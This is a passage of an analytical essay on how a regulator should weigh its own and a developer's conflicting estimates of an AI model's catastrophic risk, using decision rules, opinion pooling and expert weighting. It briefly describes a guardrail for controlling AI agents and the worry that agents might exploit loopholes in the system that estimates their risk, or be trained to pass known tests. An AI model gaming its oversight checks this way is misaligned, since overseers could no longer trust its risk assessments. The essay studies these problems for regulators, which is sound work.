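Restricting the model has the better worst-case expected result, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility rule favours it. When there are only two figures and restriction causes the same loss whichever is correct, this rule always gives the same answer as the higher-figure rule. It is milder than the maximin rule Tokson favours, under which a regulator judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however improbable. If both figures were below 1 in 5,000, a regulator using maxmin expected utility would allow the model.

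They proved that people choose this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion. Someone indifferent between two gambles with unknown odds must like a mixture of the two at least as much, because the mixture is a hedge. The proof shows that this kind of caution is coherent, but not how to choose which probabilities belong in the set.

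A regulator might instead choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines an option's regret as the gap between its result and the best result available to someone who knew the truth. The last column of the table shows that the regulator would again restrict the model under this rule.

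The two methods give different answers closer to the threshold. Write *p*R for the regulator's figure and *p*D for the developer's lower one. When the figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the regret from wrongly allowing the model is *p*R × *L* − *B*, and the regret from wrongly restricting it is *B* − *p*D × *L*. The first is larger when

(*p*R + *p*D) / 2 > *B* / *L*.

Under minimax regret, the regulator therefore compares the simple average of the two figures with the threshold. If the developer's figure is 1 in 100,000, the regulator's must exceed about 1 in 2,560 to justify a restriction. A regulator whose figure is 1 in 4,000 would allow the model.

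Regret also gives a reason for partial release. If the regulator could release 19% of the model, the largest regret would be about $1.5 billion whichever figure was correct, which is less than under a full restriction. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposed something similar for medicines, with regulators permitting limited sales of a new drug during long-term trials and allowing more as the evidence improved. For an AI model, the calculation holds only if the risk falls in proportion to access. That might be true if the danger came from ordinary users, each equally likely to cause harm, but not if it came from theft of the model's files, which a thief could copy just as easily from a limited release.

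Minimax regret has a weakness that the higher-figure rule avoids. Anderson and Zachary (2022) warn in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that adding an option nobody will choose can change the decision, so firms can game it. Suppose the developer in the worked case also proposes a much wider release, which would bring a net gain of $12 billion if its figure is correct and a net loss of $20 billion if the regulator's is. Restricting now risks a regret of $12 billion, because it would forgo the wider release. The original release risks $10.1 billion and the wider one $20 billion. The original release now has the smallest maximum regret, but only because the developer also proposed the wider one. Under maxmin expected utility the extra proposal makes no difference, because its worst result is worse than the original's.

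### The worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal for controlling AI systems while they run. It describes a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote with equal weight, the majority may outvote the one who rightly foresees harm. The committee can avoid this by acting on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, since the true probability cannot be higher than that.

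Some theories are more believable than others, so Bengio and colleagues limit the search to plausible ones. They rank the theories by their probability given the data, and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Their bound on the risk is the highest harm probability among the theories they keep. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's probability before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true risk never exceeds this bound. For example, if the true theory started with a probability of 10% and the user accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, *α* must be below 0.5%.

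With two figures, a regulator that set *α* at 10% would act on the higher figure only if that figure had at least a 10% chance of being correct. In the worked case, this threshold is still slightly too cautious, because restricting lowers expected cost only when that chance is above 19%. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if the true theory is on the list. If the developer and the regulator have both overlooked the same hazard, the true risk may be higher than either figure.

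Bengio and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. Guardrails blocked any action whose estimated risk of explosion was too high. Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with *α* near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but collected very little reward. With *α* near one, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the risk over all the theories. Bengio and colleagues list avoiding large overestimates of harm as an open problem. It would be harder for a regulator, because the simulated agent learned from every turn, while a regulator sees few catastrophes or none.

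### Why the larger estimate tends to be too high

Even if both assessors are honest and competent, choosing the larger of their figures favours whichever one has erred upwards. Suppose that each estimates the logarithm of the risk without bias, and that their errors follow bell curves with the same standard deviation *σ*. A formula that Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, set out for circuit designers then gives the average amount by which the larger estimate exceeds the truth:

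*σ* × √((1 − *ρ*) / π),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors. For independent errors *ρ* is zero and the excess is 0.56 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is a factor of five, the larger figure is typically about 2.5 times too high.

Acting on the higher figure makes the regulator more likely to overestimate a model's risk and less likely to underestimate it. Suppose a model's true risk is one standard deviation below the threshold. A single estimate would wrongly put it above the threshold 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of two independent estimates does so is 1 − 0.84², or 29%. If the true risk is instead one standard deviation above the threshold, a single estimate falls below the threshold 16% of the time, but both do so only 0.16² of the time, or about 2.5%.

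Two assessors of the same AI model are unlikely to make independent errors, because they may read the same research, run the same public tests and rely on data from the developer. The more similar their errors are, the less the higher figure differs from a single estimate.

| | One estimate | Larger of two, independent errors | Larger of two, correlation 0.5 | Larger of two, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
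| Average excess (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| False restriction | 16% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| False approval | 16% | 2.5% | 6% | 10% |

### Requiring two approvals

Acting on the higher figure is the same as requiring two approvals, because the higher figure is below the threshold only when both are. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compare a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if successive reviewers all approve it, with a polyarchy, where any one reviewer's approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones, so the better structure depends on how common each kind of project is and how bad each mistake is.

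If one model is as far above the threshold as another is below it, requiring the second approval lowers the chance of wrongly approving the first by exactly as many percentage points as it raises the chance of wrongly restricting the second. Both changes are about 13 points if the errors are independent and about 6 if their correlation is 0.8.

That exchange is worthwhile only if enough of the models that reach the regulator are dangerous. Suppose again that one standard deviation is a factor of five. A model one standard deviation above the threshold has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and wrongly approving it costs $8 billion. A model one standard deviation below has a risk of 1 in 25,000, and wrongly restricting it costs $1.6 billion. The second approval is therefore worthwhile if more than one in six of these models is really above the threshold.

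Even when reducing false approvals is worth some extra false restrictions, acting on the higher figure causes more false restrictions than necessary. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a regulator could instead average the logarithms of the estimates and add a suitable safety margin. This could keep the false approval rate at 2.5% while lowering the false restriction rate from 29% to 19%.

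### Caution on top of caution

So far the regulator's figure has been its best estimate, but regulators often build caution into their figures from the start, and the higher-figure rule then adds more. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how US agencies assessed cancer risks. If one set of assumptions gave a risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gave 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate.

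Assessors have made cautious choices at each step of an assessment, and the effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. In the worked case, a regulator that reached 1 in 1,000 this way would have a best estimate of 1 in 32,000, well below the threshold. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts who considered two possible values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

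Nichols and Zeckhauser also argue that exaggerating risks can make people less safe, because some risks are exaggerated more than others. They compare a chemical that causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people a year with another that is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. A regulator that looked only at the high estimates would ban the second, even though its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it blocked a new model with uncertain risks and users stayed with an older one whose risks were well known and larger.

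Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the mean of the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If the public dreads a particular harm, officials should count that harm as worse, not as more likely. Defenders of the higher-figure rule may reply that a catastrophe is a special case. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, but most of their evidence concerns scattered cancer cases. An irreversible global disaster is different in kind, though their advice still works for it. A regulator that valued the catastrophe in the worked case at $50 trillion instead of $10 trillion would lower its threshold to 1 in 25,000, and everyone could see how much caution it had added and why.

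### Risks on the other side

The rule treats a restriction as safe. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that precaution in general "offers no guidance at all", because both acting and failing to act can be dangerous. Mythos 5 illustrates the danger of acting, since the trusted organisations that lost access to it in June had been using it for defensive security work.

Suppose that restricting the model in the worked case left a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an equally costly cyberattack that the model would have helped defenders prevent. Restriction would then cost $12 billion a year, with $10 billion in expected loss and $2 billion in lost benefits. Releasing the model has an expected loss of $10 billion on the regulator's own figure, so a regulator that applied worst-case reasoning consistently would allow release. A regulator that applied the higher-figure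 rule only to the dangers of release would never make this comparison.

Officials have personal reasons to be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving bad drugs compared with blocking good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The public may also push regulators toward caution. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* estimated what people would pay to reduce such risks and found that people overreact to new threats.

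Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further and say that, between two drugs with the same expected risk, a regulator should prefer the one whose risk is more uncertain, because the regulator can learn from the drug's use and then change its decision. This is sensible for a drug whose side effects appear in a few patients first, but much less so for an AI model if the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, or if the developer has published the model's files and cannot recall them.

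### One alarming estimate

A regulator that acts on the highest figure lets whoever produces it control the decision completely. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, discusses under the heading "hyperanxiety" what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates a catastrophe. High figures are easy to find. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. That is over 2% a year, about a hundred times the threshold in the worked case. But the experts were judging broad categories of risk, not one model, and their examples of catastrophe began at $100 billion in losses or a million deaths. A regulator that used their figures without adjusting for this would restrict every model.

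Limiting the rule to the regulator's and developer's figures prevents the worst of this problem, since no outsider's estimate can then decide the outcome. The problem grows quickly if the regulator also counts independent evaluators' figures. With five independent estimates, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly put a model above the threshold when its risk is one standard deviation below. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, examined how many members of a committee should have to agree before a project goes ahead. If the regulator needed only four of the five estimates to be below the threshold to approve a model, the chance of wrongly restricting that model would fall to 18%, and the chance of wrongly approving one equally far above the threshold would be about 0.3%. Few regulators could find five assessors whose errors were independent,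 but even if the errors were partly correlated, allowing one dissent would protect the decision from a single outlier.

Another remedy is to give a doubtful estimate less weight instead of including or excluding it outright. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) let the decision maker give each possibility a weight from zero to one, according to how far it belongs on the list of things that could be true. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. In the worked case, a regulator that minimised weighted regret and gave the developer's figure full weight would restrict the model if it gave its own figure a weight above 1.9 / 8, or about 0.24.

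Dominitz and Manski suggest three conditions for a reasonable decision rule. It should never choose an option that another option beats or equals in every case, it should ignore possibilities with zero weight, and it should keep choosing an option if the only change is more weight on a possibility in which that option is best. They find that weighted minimax regret always meets these conditions, but a weighted worst-case rule often breaks one of the last two, because multiplying a good result by a weight near zero can make it look like the worst. A regulator worried about extreme estimates therefore cannot simply attach weights to the worst-case rule.

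### How a developer would respond

If the regulator acts on the higher figure and its own estimate is above the threshold, the model is blocked whatever the developer reports. If the regulator's estimate is below the threshold, the developer can release the model by reporting any figure that is also below it. A developer that knows this rule and cares only about release therefore never gains by reporting a figure above the threshold, but it also has no reason to lower a figure that is already below it, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. If the regulator averaged the two estimates instead, a lower report would always help the developer.

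The rule also gives developers a reason to understate risk when an honest report would be most useful. Suppose a developer finds a danger the regulator missed, and estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000 when the regulator estimates 1 in 20,000. The developer can't release the model if it reports its own estimate, but it can if it reports 1 in 10,000. If every developer reported a figure low enough to pass, the regulator would in effect have only its own estimate, and false approvals of a model one standard deviation above the threshold would rise from 2.5% back to 16%. How often developers would understate risks is an empirical question.

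Since only the regulator's estimate can then block a release, developers would put their effort into changing it. Some of that effort would be useful, as when Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight other models in June gave officials information they needed. But a developer can also choose tests that make its model look good, or train the model to pass tests the developer knows the regulator will run. Bengio and colleagues similarly worry that AI agents might learn to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates their risk. If the regulator relies heavily on the developer's tests, the two estimates will also share errors.

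The developer could instead try to keep evidence from the regulator, by limiting access to the model or answering questions slowly. Whether this works depends on how the regulator treats gaps in its knowledge. If a regulator's median estimate is 1 in 20,000, with the lognormal uncertainty described earlier, and good evidence has narrowed its spread to half an order of magnitude, its mean is about 1 in 10,000 and it allows the model. Poor access that leaves a spread of one full order of magnitude raises the mean to about 1 in 1,400, so the regulator restricts the model and the developer is worse off for withholding evidence. The tactic succeeds against a regulator that counts only the dangers it can document, because its total leaves out any danger it never hears about.

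A regulator that uses the higher-figure rule should therefore widen its range when evidence is missing, and tell developers in advance that it will. It also needs to reduce the disadvantage of being candid. It could let a developer that reports a high figure add safeguards and submit a new estimate before any restriction takes effect, and could penalise one that hid what it knew. Developers would then benefit from reporting a danger early, while there was still time to fix it.

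## Should the two figures be combined, and with what weights?

A regulator that acts on the higher figure ignores the lower one, even when the developer has good evidence for it. The regulator could instead combine the two figures into one probability and compare that with the threshold. In the worked case, the decision depends on which kind of average the regulator uses and how much weight it gives each figure.

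### Two kinds of average

Write *w* for the weight on the regulator's figure, *p*R, which leaves 1 − *w* for the developer's figure, *p*D. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

*p* = *w* × *p*R + (1 − *w*) × *p*D.

The geometric pool averages the logarithms instead:

log *p* = *w* × log *p*R + (1 − *w*) × log *p*D.

With equal weights, the linear pool of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 2,000, so the regulator restricts the model. The geometric pool is 1 in 10,000, so the regulator allows it.

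Strictly speaking, statisticians also take the geometric average of the probabilities of no catastrophe, then rescale the two averages so that they add up to one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Rescaling makes almost no difference to probabilities as small as these, but it matters for larger ones. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1% and 50%, which have a geometric pool of about 3% and a linear pool of 25%.

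The linear pool reaches the threshold of 1 in 5,000 when *w* is about 0.19, by the same calculation as for the Fable 5 bypass. For the geometric pool, the base-10 logarithms of the regulator's figure, the developer's figure and the threshold are −3, −5 and −3.70, so

*w* = (−3.70 + 5) / (−3 + 5) ≈ 0.65.

A regulator that gives its own figure a weight between 19% and 65% will therefore restrict the model under the linear pool and allow it under the geometric pool.

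| Weight on the regulator's figure | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 (allow) | 1 in 63,000 (allow) |
| 25% | 1 in 3,900 (restrict) | 1 in 32,000 (allow) |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 (restrict) | 1 in 10,000 (allow) |
| 75% | 1 in 1,300 (restrict) | 1 in 3,200 (restrict) |

### If one of the figures is right

The best argument for the linear pool assumes that exactly one of the figures is correct and that *w* is the chance that it is the regulator's. The law of total probability then gives the chance of a catastrophe as *w* × *p*R + (1 − *w*) × *p*D, which is the linear pool. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) combines statistical models in the same way, weighting each by the probability that it is the correct one.

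A regulator that wants to minimise expected loss should therefore compare the linear pool with *B* / *L*. If it thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is $5.05 billion a year from allowing the model and $2 billion from restricting it. If it used the geometric pool instead, it would put the expected loss from allowing the model at $1 billion and allow it. By the regulator's own beliefs, that decision would cost an average of $3.05 billion a year more than restricting the model.

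The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone in this position, who knows nothing about a subject and hears two experts put the probability of an event at 10% and 1%. The linear pool is 5.5% and the geometric pool is about 3%. If the person can't tell which expert to trust, 5.5% is the probability to use for bets.

Often, though, neither figure is exactly right, and both may be rough estimates of a risk that lies somewhere between them. Estimates of small risks tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as ten times too high or five times too low, so the natural midpoint is the geometric pool, 1 in 10,000.

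The threshold formula needs a mean, but the geometric pool gives a midpoint. Adding about half an order of magnitude of lognormal uncertainty would raise the mean from 1 in 10,000 to the threshold of 1 in 5,000. The two figures already include the uncertainty that each side admits to, but the geometric pool adds none for their disagreement. When two competent assessors differ by a factor of a hundred, half an order of magnitude of extra uncertainty seems modest. A regulator could therefore accept the geometric pool as its central estimate and still have good reason to restrict the model.

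### The case for the geometric pool

Philosophers and statisticians often choose between pools by asking which conditions a good one should meet. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider two that seem fair: the group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities its members give that event, and if the members agree on every probability, the group should agree with them. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools meet both conditions. Dietrich and List think this justifies the linear pool as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of their evidence.

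They favour the geometric pool for people who share the same evidence but interpret it differently, because it is "externally Bayesian". This means the group gets the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before pooling or pool first and then update the result. With the linear pool, the two orders can give different answers, so someone could influence the decision by choosing when to reveal the evidence.

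This objection to the linear pool matters little for rare catastrophes. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The equal linear pool rises to about 1 in 200 whether the regulator averages the two figures before or after updating on the finding. The order matters only if the evidence is strong enough to make a catastrophe fairly likely. If the finding were a thousand times as likely, updating first would give 26% and averaging first would give 34%, both far above any sensible threshold.

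The geometric pool has its own inconsistency, which could matter more to a regulator. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that if two events cannot both happen, the linear pool gives the same total whether the probabilities of each are pooled and then added, or added and then pooled. The geometric pool can give different totals, and no formula passes both this test and the externally Bayesian one.

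Suppose the regulator estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack at 9 in 10,000 and of a biological attack at 1 in 10,000, while the developer estimates them at 1 in a million and 9 in a million. The regulator's total is 1 in 1,000, the developer's is 1 in 100,000, and the geometric pool of the two is 1 in 10,000. If the regulator instead pools the estimates for each hazard and then adds the results, it gets about 1 in 17,000. Splitting up the hazards can only lower the pooled total or leave it the same, so a developer would want a regulator that uses geometric pooling to work from a long list of narrow hazards.

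*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the main methods. Genest, Zidek and fellow statistician Dennis Lindley criticised tests that judge pools by these inconsistencies. They argued that a pooled probability need not behave like one person's belief, because it isn't one.

A more practical argument for the geometric pool is that it responds more to very low estimates. If the developer in the worked case lowered its figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the equal linear pool would move only from 1 in 1,980 to 1 in 2,000. That change is too small if the developer has just found convincing evidence that the model can't do the harm. The geometric pool would fall tenfold, to 1 in 100,000.

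Many forecasters also prefer to average odds because this has tended to score better than averaging probabilities on questions whose answers later became known. This evidence may not carry over to catastrophes, since few of those questions have probabilities near 1 in 100,000. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* links the geometric pool to the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and says the choice of pool should depend on how people assess the forecasts. A regulator's loss in the worked case, by contrast, is in dollars and rises in proportion to the probability.

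### When each side knows something different

The developer and the regulator rarely have the same evidence. Dietrich and List show that when each party has separate private evidence, the group should multiply the probabilities instead of averaging them, and then correct for what everyone believed at the start. For two small probabilities, this comes to

*p* ≈ *p*R × *p*D / *p*0,

where *p*0 is the probability that both parties would have given before looking at their own evidence.

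If the regulator and the developer both started at 1 in 10,000, the regulator's evidence raised its estimate tenfold and the developer's lowered its estimate tenfold. The two changes cancel out, so the combined figure is 1 in 10,000. If both started at 1 in 1,000, the regulator's evidence changed nothing and the developer's lowered its estimate a hundredfold. The combined figure is then 1 in 100,000, and the regulator should allow the model. If both started at 1 in 100,000, the regulator's evidence raised its estimate a hundredfold and the developer's changed nothing. The combined figure is then 1 in 1,000, and the regulator should restrict the model.

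The same two figures can therefore justify opposite decisions. Before choosing an average, a regulator should ask the developer what its initial estimate was and what evidence changed it, and answer the same questions about its own. The formula is hard to use because it assumes that the two sides' evidence doesn't overlap. If the regulator relied on the developer's test results, the formula would count those results twice.

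Clemen and Winkler's *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999) concludes that no single method of combining estimates is best in all circumstances. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025), a more recent survey, also covers methods that use imprecise probabilities. A regulator that kept a range of probabilities instead of a single pooled figure would still need a rule for acting on the range, such as the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

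### Weights from a track record

If the weights represent the chance that each side is right, the regulator needs a way to estimate that chance. It has an interest in favoring its own figure, so a weight it chose without such a method would be unlikely to persuade anyone else.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-tested alternative, known as the classical model. Experts answer the questions that the decision depends on, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organisers then calculate two scores, as Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

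Statistical accuracy measures how plausible it is that the expert's stated probabilities are right, given the true answers. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth seven times out of ten gets a score close to zero. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy falls below a cutoff. The combined estimate is a linear pool, which is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

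Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the combined estimate on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

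Performance weights won because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were more accurate. In the larger set, their average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy small relative to the gain in informativeness. The tradeoff may be worse for a regulator concerned with rare disasters, because a range that is too narrow would do more harm than one that is too wide.

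Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method's weights give experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question, and whether its advantage lasts on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tried to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

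Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question helps the experts who got it wrong. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands on each side equally often, the two deserve equal weight. Removing one tail from the record gives the expert who expected heads four times the weight of the other. The combination then gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. When Cooke split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other, performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. His explanation is convincing, although he devised the method and co-wrote most of the favourable tests. Other researchers still doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough for unequal weights to be worth the trouble.

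In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination was the best expert alone. A regulator that used the classical model with only two parties should expect this fairly often, and the combined figure would then be either the developer's or the regulator's.

A regulator that kept equal weights could still learn from the scores. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. If the developer's ranges are usually too narrow, the regulator should widen them, which raises the mean.

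### Catastrophes leave nothing to score

The weights are hard to set because neither side has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Suppose a regulator starts with equal weights on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, applies the same two figures to every model, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each uneventful year. After 100 model-years without a catastrophe, the weight on the higher figure would have fallen only from 50% to 47.5%. It would take about 1,450 model-years to fall to 19%, the weight at which the linear pool crosses the threshold. A single catastrophe would raise the weight to 99%, but by then the update would come too late to be useful.

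The regulator could instead score both sides' predictions on questions that can be answered sooner. It might ask how often a monitoring system will catch a planted attack, how long outside testers will need to find a jailbreak, or how many less capable models can reproduce a dangerous result. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic could have predicted how many models would reproduce the result before anyone ran the comparison.

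Skill at such questions may not carry over to catastrophes. Cooke and colleagues found some evidence that skill is real. When they randomly shuffled experts' answers among the members of each panel, chance could not produce differences as large as those between the real experts. But all the questions those experts answered were similar. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, acknowledges that the quantities people most want to know usually can't be observed in time for the decision, so almost all the validation uses calibration questions alone. A developer could be excellent at predicting how its monitoring performs but poor at predicting what a determined state would do with stolen model files.

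Weights could also be based on access to evidence. A developer that has run thousands of tests deserves more weight on the model's abilities than an agency that has seen only a summary, and an agency with good intelligence deserves more weight on questions about attackers. A single weight for each party's whole estimate can't reflect both advantages.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds that the combined result can be very sensitive to how much the sources depend on each other. This matters if the regulator adds more sources. Suppose four evaluators reanalyse the developer's data and also get 1 in 100,000. If the regulator weights all six figures equally, the weight on its own figure falls to 17%, and the linear pool drops below the threshold. The evaluators would have changed the decision without adding any new evidence about the model. They should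 share one weight with the developer unless they ran their own tests.

### Treating the developer's figure as evidence

A regulator could treat the developer's figure as evidence that may be unreliable, instead of averaging it with its own. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) set out this approach, in which the decision maker first writes down what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how far the expert's opinion should change their own.

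*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) develops a similar approach, in which an outside investigator uses someone else's probabilities to update their own. It describes a weather forecaster who gives a two-thirds chance of rain on days when it rains only half the time. The forecasts are still useful if people remember "that his 2/3 actually means 1/2". Similarly, if a regulator knew that developers' figures tended to be ten times too low, it could read 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 10,000. The equal geometric pool would then be about 1 in 3,200, and the regulator would restrict the model. It would do the same if the figures tended to be too low by any factor greater than four.

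Bayes' rule also shows how much a reassuring report from an interested source is worth. Suppose the regulator's board thinks its staff's figure of 1 in 1,000 and the lower figure of 1 in 100,000 equally likely to be correct before it hears from the developer. It believes that a developer with a safe model would report the lower figure 95% of the time, and that a developer with a dangerous model would still do so 60% of the time, through optimism or self-interest. When the lower figure arrives, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

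0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%.

This is still above 19%, so the board should restrict the model. The developer's report would change the decision only if developers with dangerous models gave such reports less than about 23% of the time. If they always gave them, as developers with safe models nearly always do, the report would provide no useful evidence of safety.

A high report, by contrast, is very informative because it goes against the developer's interest. Under the same assumptions, a report of 1 in 1,000 would raise the chance of danger to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. An average with fixed weights ignores this difference because it gives the developer's figure the same weight whether it is high or low.

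This is the most logical of the methods, but Dietrich and List point out that it requires a probability for every combination of reports in every possible state of the world, and that it is unclear where these would come from or how a group would agree on them. In the example, the decision depends on the 60%, for which no regulator has good data. Developers who learn that the regulator multiplies their figures by ten can also cancel the correction by dividing by ten before they report. A regulator would do better to estimate the lean from questions whose answers it can check than to announce a fixed multiplier.

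### How low can a developer push the result?

The two pools give very different results when a developer reports whatever figure helps it. Under an equal linear pool, the result is always at least half the regulator's figure. In the worked case, that minimum is 1 in 2,000, so the regulator will restrict the model even if the developer reports zero. The same is true whenever the regulator's figure is above 1 in 2,500.

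The developer has some influence when the regulator's figure is closer to the threshold. If the regulator's figure is 1 in 4,000, the model passes when the developer reports a risk of 1 in 6,700 or lower. A developer that believed the risk was 1 in 5,500 would have a reason to understate it.

An equal geometric pool has no such floor. The developer can get the model approved by reporting a figure below the squared threshold divided by the regulator's figure. If the regulator's figure is 1 in 1,000, any report below 1 in 25,000 is enough. If the regulator found an alarming weakness and raised its figure to 1 in 100, the developer would only need to report a figure below about 1 in 250,000. A report of zero would make the combined figure zero whatever the regulator had found, which is why Dietrich and List define the geometric pool only for people who give every possibility some chance.

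The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because one very high estimate can dominate it. Suppose a regulator gives 99% of the weight to a figure of 1 in 100,000 and 1% to an outsider who puts the risk at 10%. The linear pool is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the outsider's estimate, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 91,000. An agency that wanted to block a model for other reasons could also exploit an equally weighted linear pool by reporting any risk above 1 in 2,500.

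One fix is to limit how far a figure can move the result. The regulator might treat any developer figure below a tenth of the regulator's own as equal to that tenth. In the worked case, the developer's 1 in 100,000 would count as 1 in 10,000, the equally weighted geometric pool would be about 1 in 3,200, and the regulator would restrict the model. The developer could not change this result by reporting an even lower number.

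But close cases then depend on the size of the cap. If the cap were a thirtieth instead of a tenth, the geometric pool would be about 1 in 5,500 and the model would pass. A cap also discards real evidence that a risk is tiny. The regulator could let a developer go below the cap if it supplied evidence of a specified kind, which would make the developer prove at least part of its figure.

Another repair is to use the median, since one extreme report can't move it far. With only two figures, the median is their average, so the regulator needs a third. If an independent evaluator estimates 1 in 3,000, the median in the worked case is 1 in 3,000, and it stays there even if the developer reports 1 in 10 billion. But whenever the regulator's and developer's estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, the median falls on the same side as the evaluator's. The evaluator alone then decides those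 cases, so a developer would try to influence who gets that job.

### What an average hides

A more basic objection is that averaging hides the reason for the disagreement. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much of Fable 5's protection the bypass defeated, and an average of their figures would have revealed nothing about that question. A test might have answered it, and could have been more useful than any choice of weights. The average may also be a number that nobody believes. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts, one confident that a quantity is between 0 and 1 and the other that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts would reject.

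A regulator can average the estimates behind the two risk figures instead of the figures themselves. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, propose pooling the probabilities of basic events and deriving the other probabilities from the results. Seismic hazard studies for nuclear plants also break the problem into parts before combining experts' views.

Suppose both sides agree that if an attack gets past the safeguards, it has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a serious attempt and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The developer puts each of these at 1 in 100. Multiplying each side's three numbers gives the original estimates of 1 in 1,000 for the regulator and 1 in 100,000 for the developer.

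The regulator can now give each side more weight on what it knows best. Putting 90% of the weight on its own estimate of attempts gives 9.1%, and putting 90% on the developer's estimate of safeguard failure gives 1.9%. Multiplying these by the agreed 1 in 10 gives about 1 in 5,800, so the regulator should allow the model. If it weighted both sides equally throughout, the result would be about 1 in 3,300, and it should not allow the model. Either way, the developer can see which estimate to challenge and what evidence would change the decision.

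Multiplying the averages assumes that whether a side is right about attackers is unrelated to whether it is right about safeguards. If the developer is simply more optimistic about everything, the side that is right about one is probably right about the other. With equal weights, the combined risk would then rise back towards 1 in 2,000.

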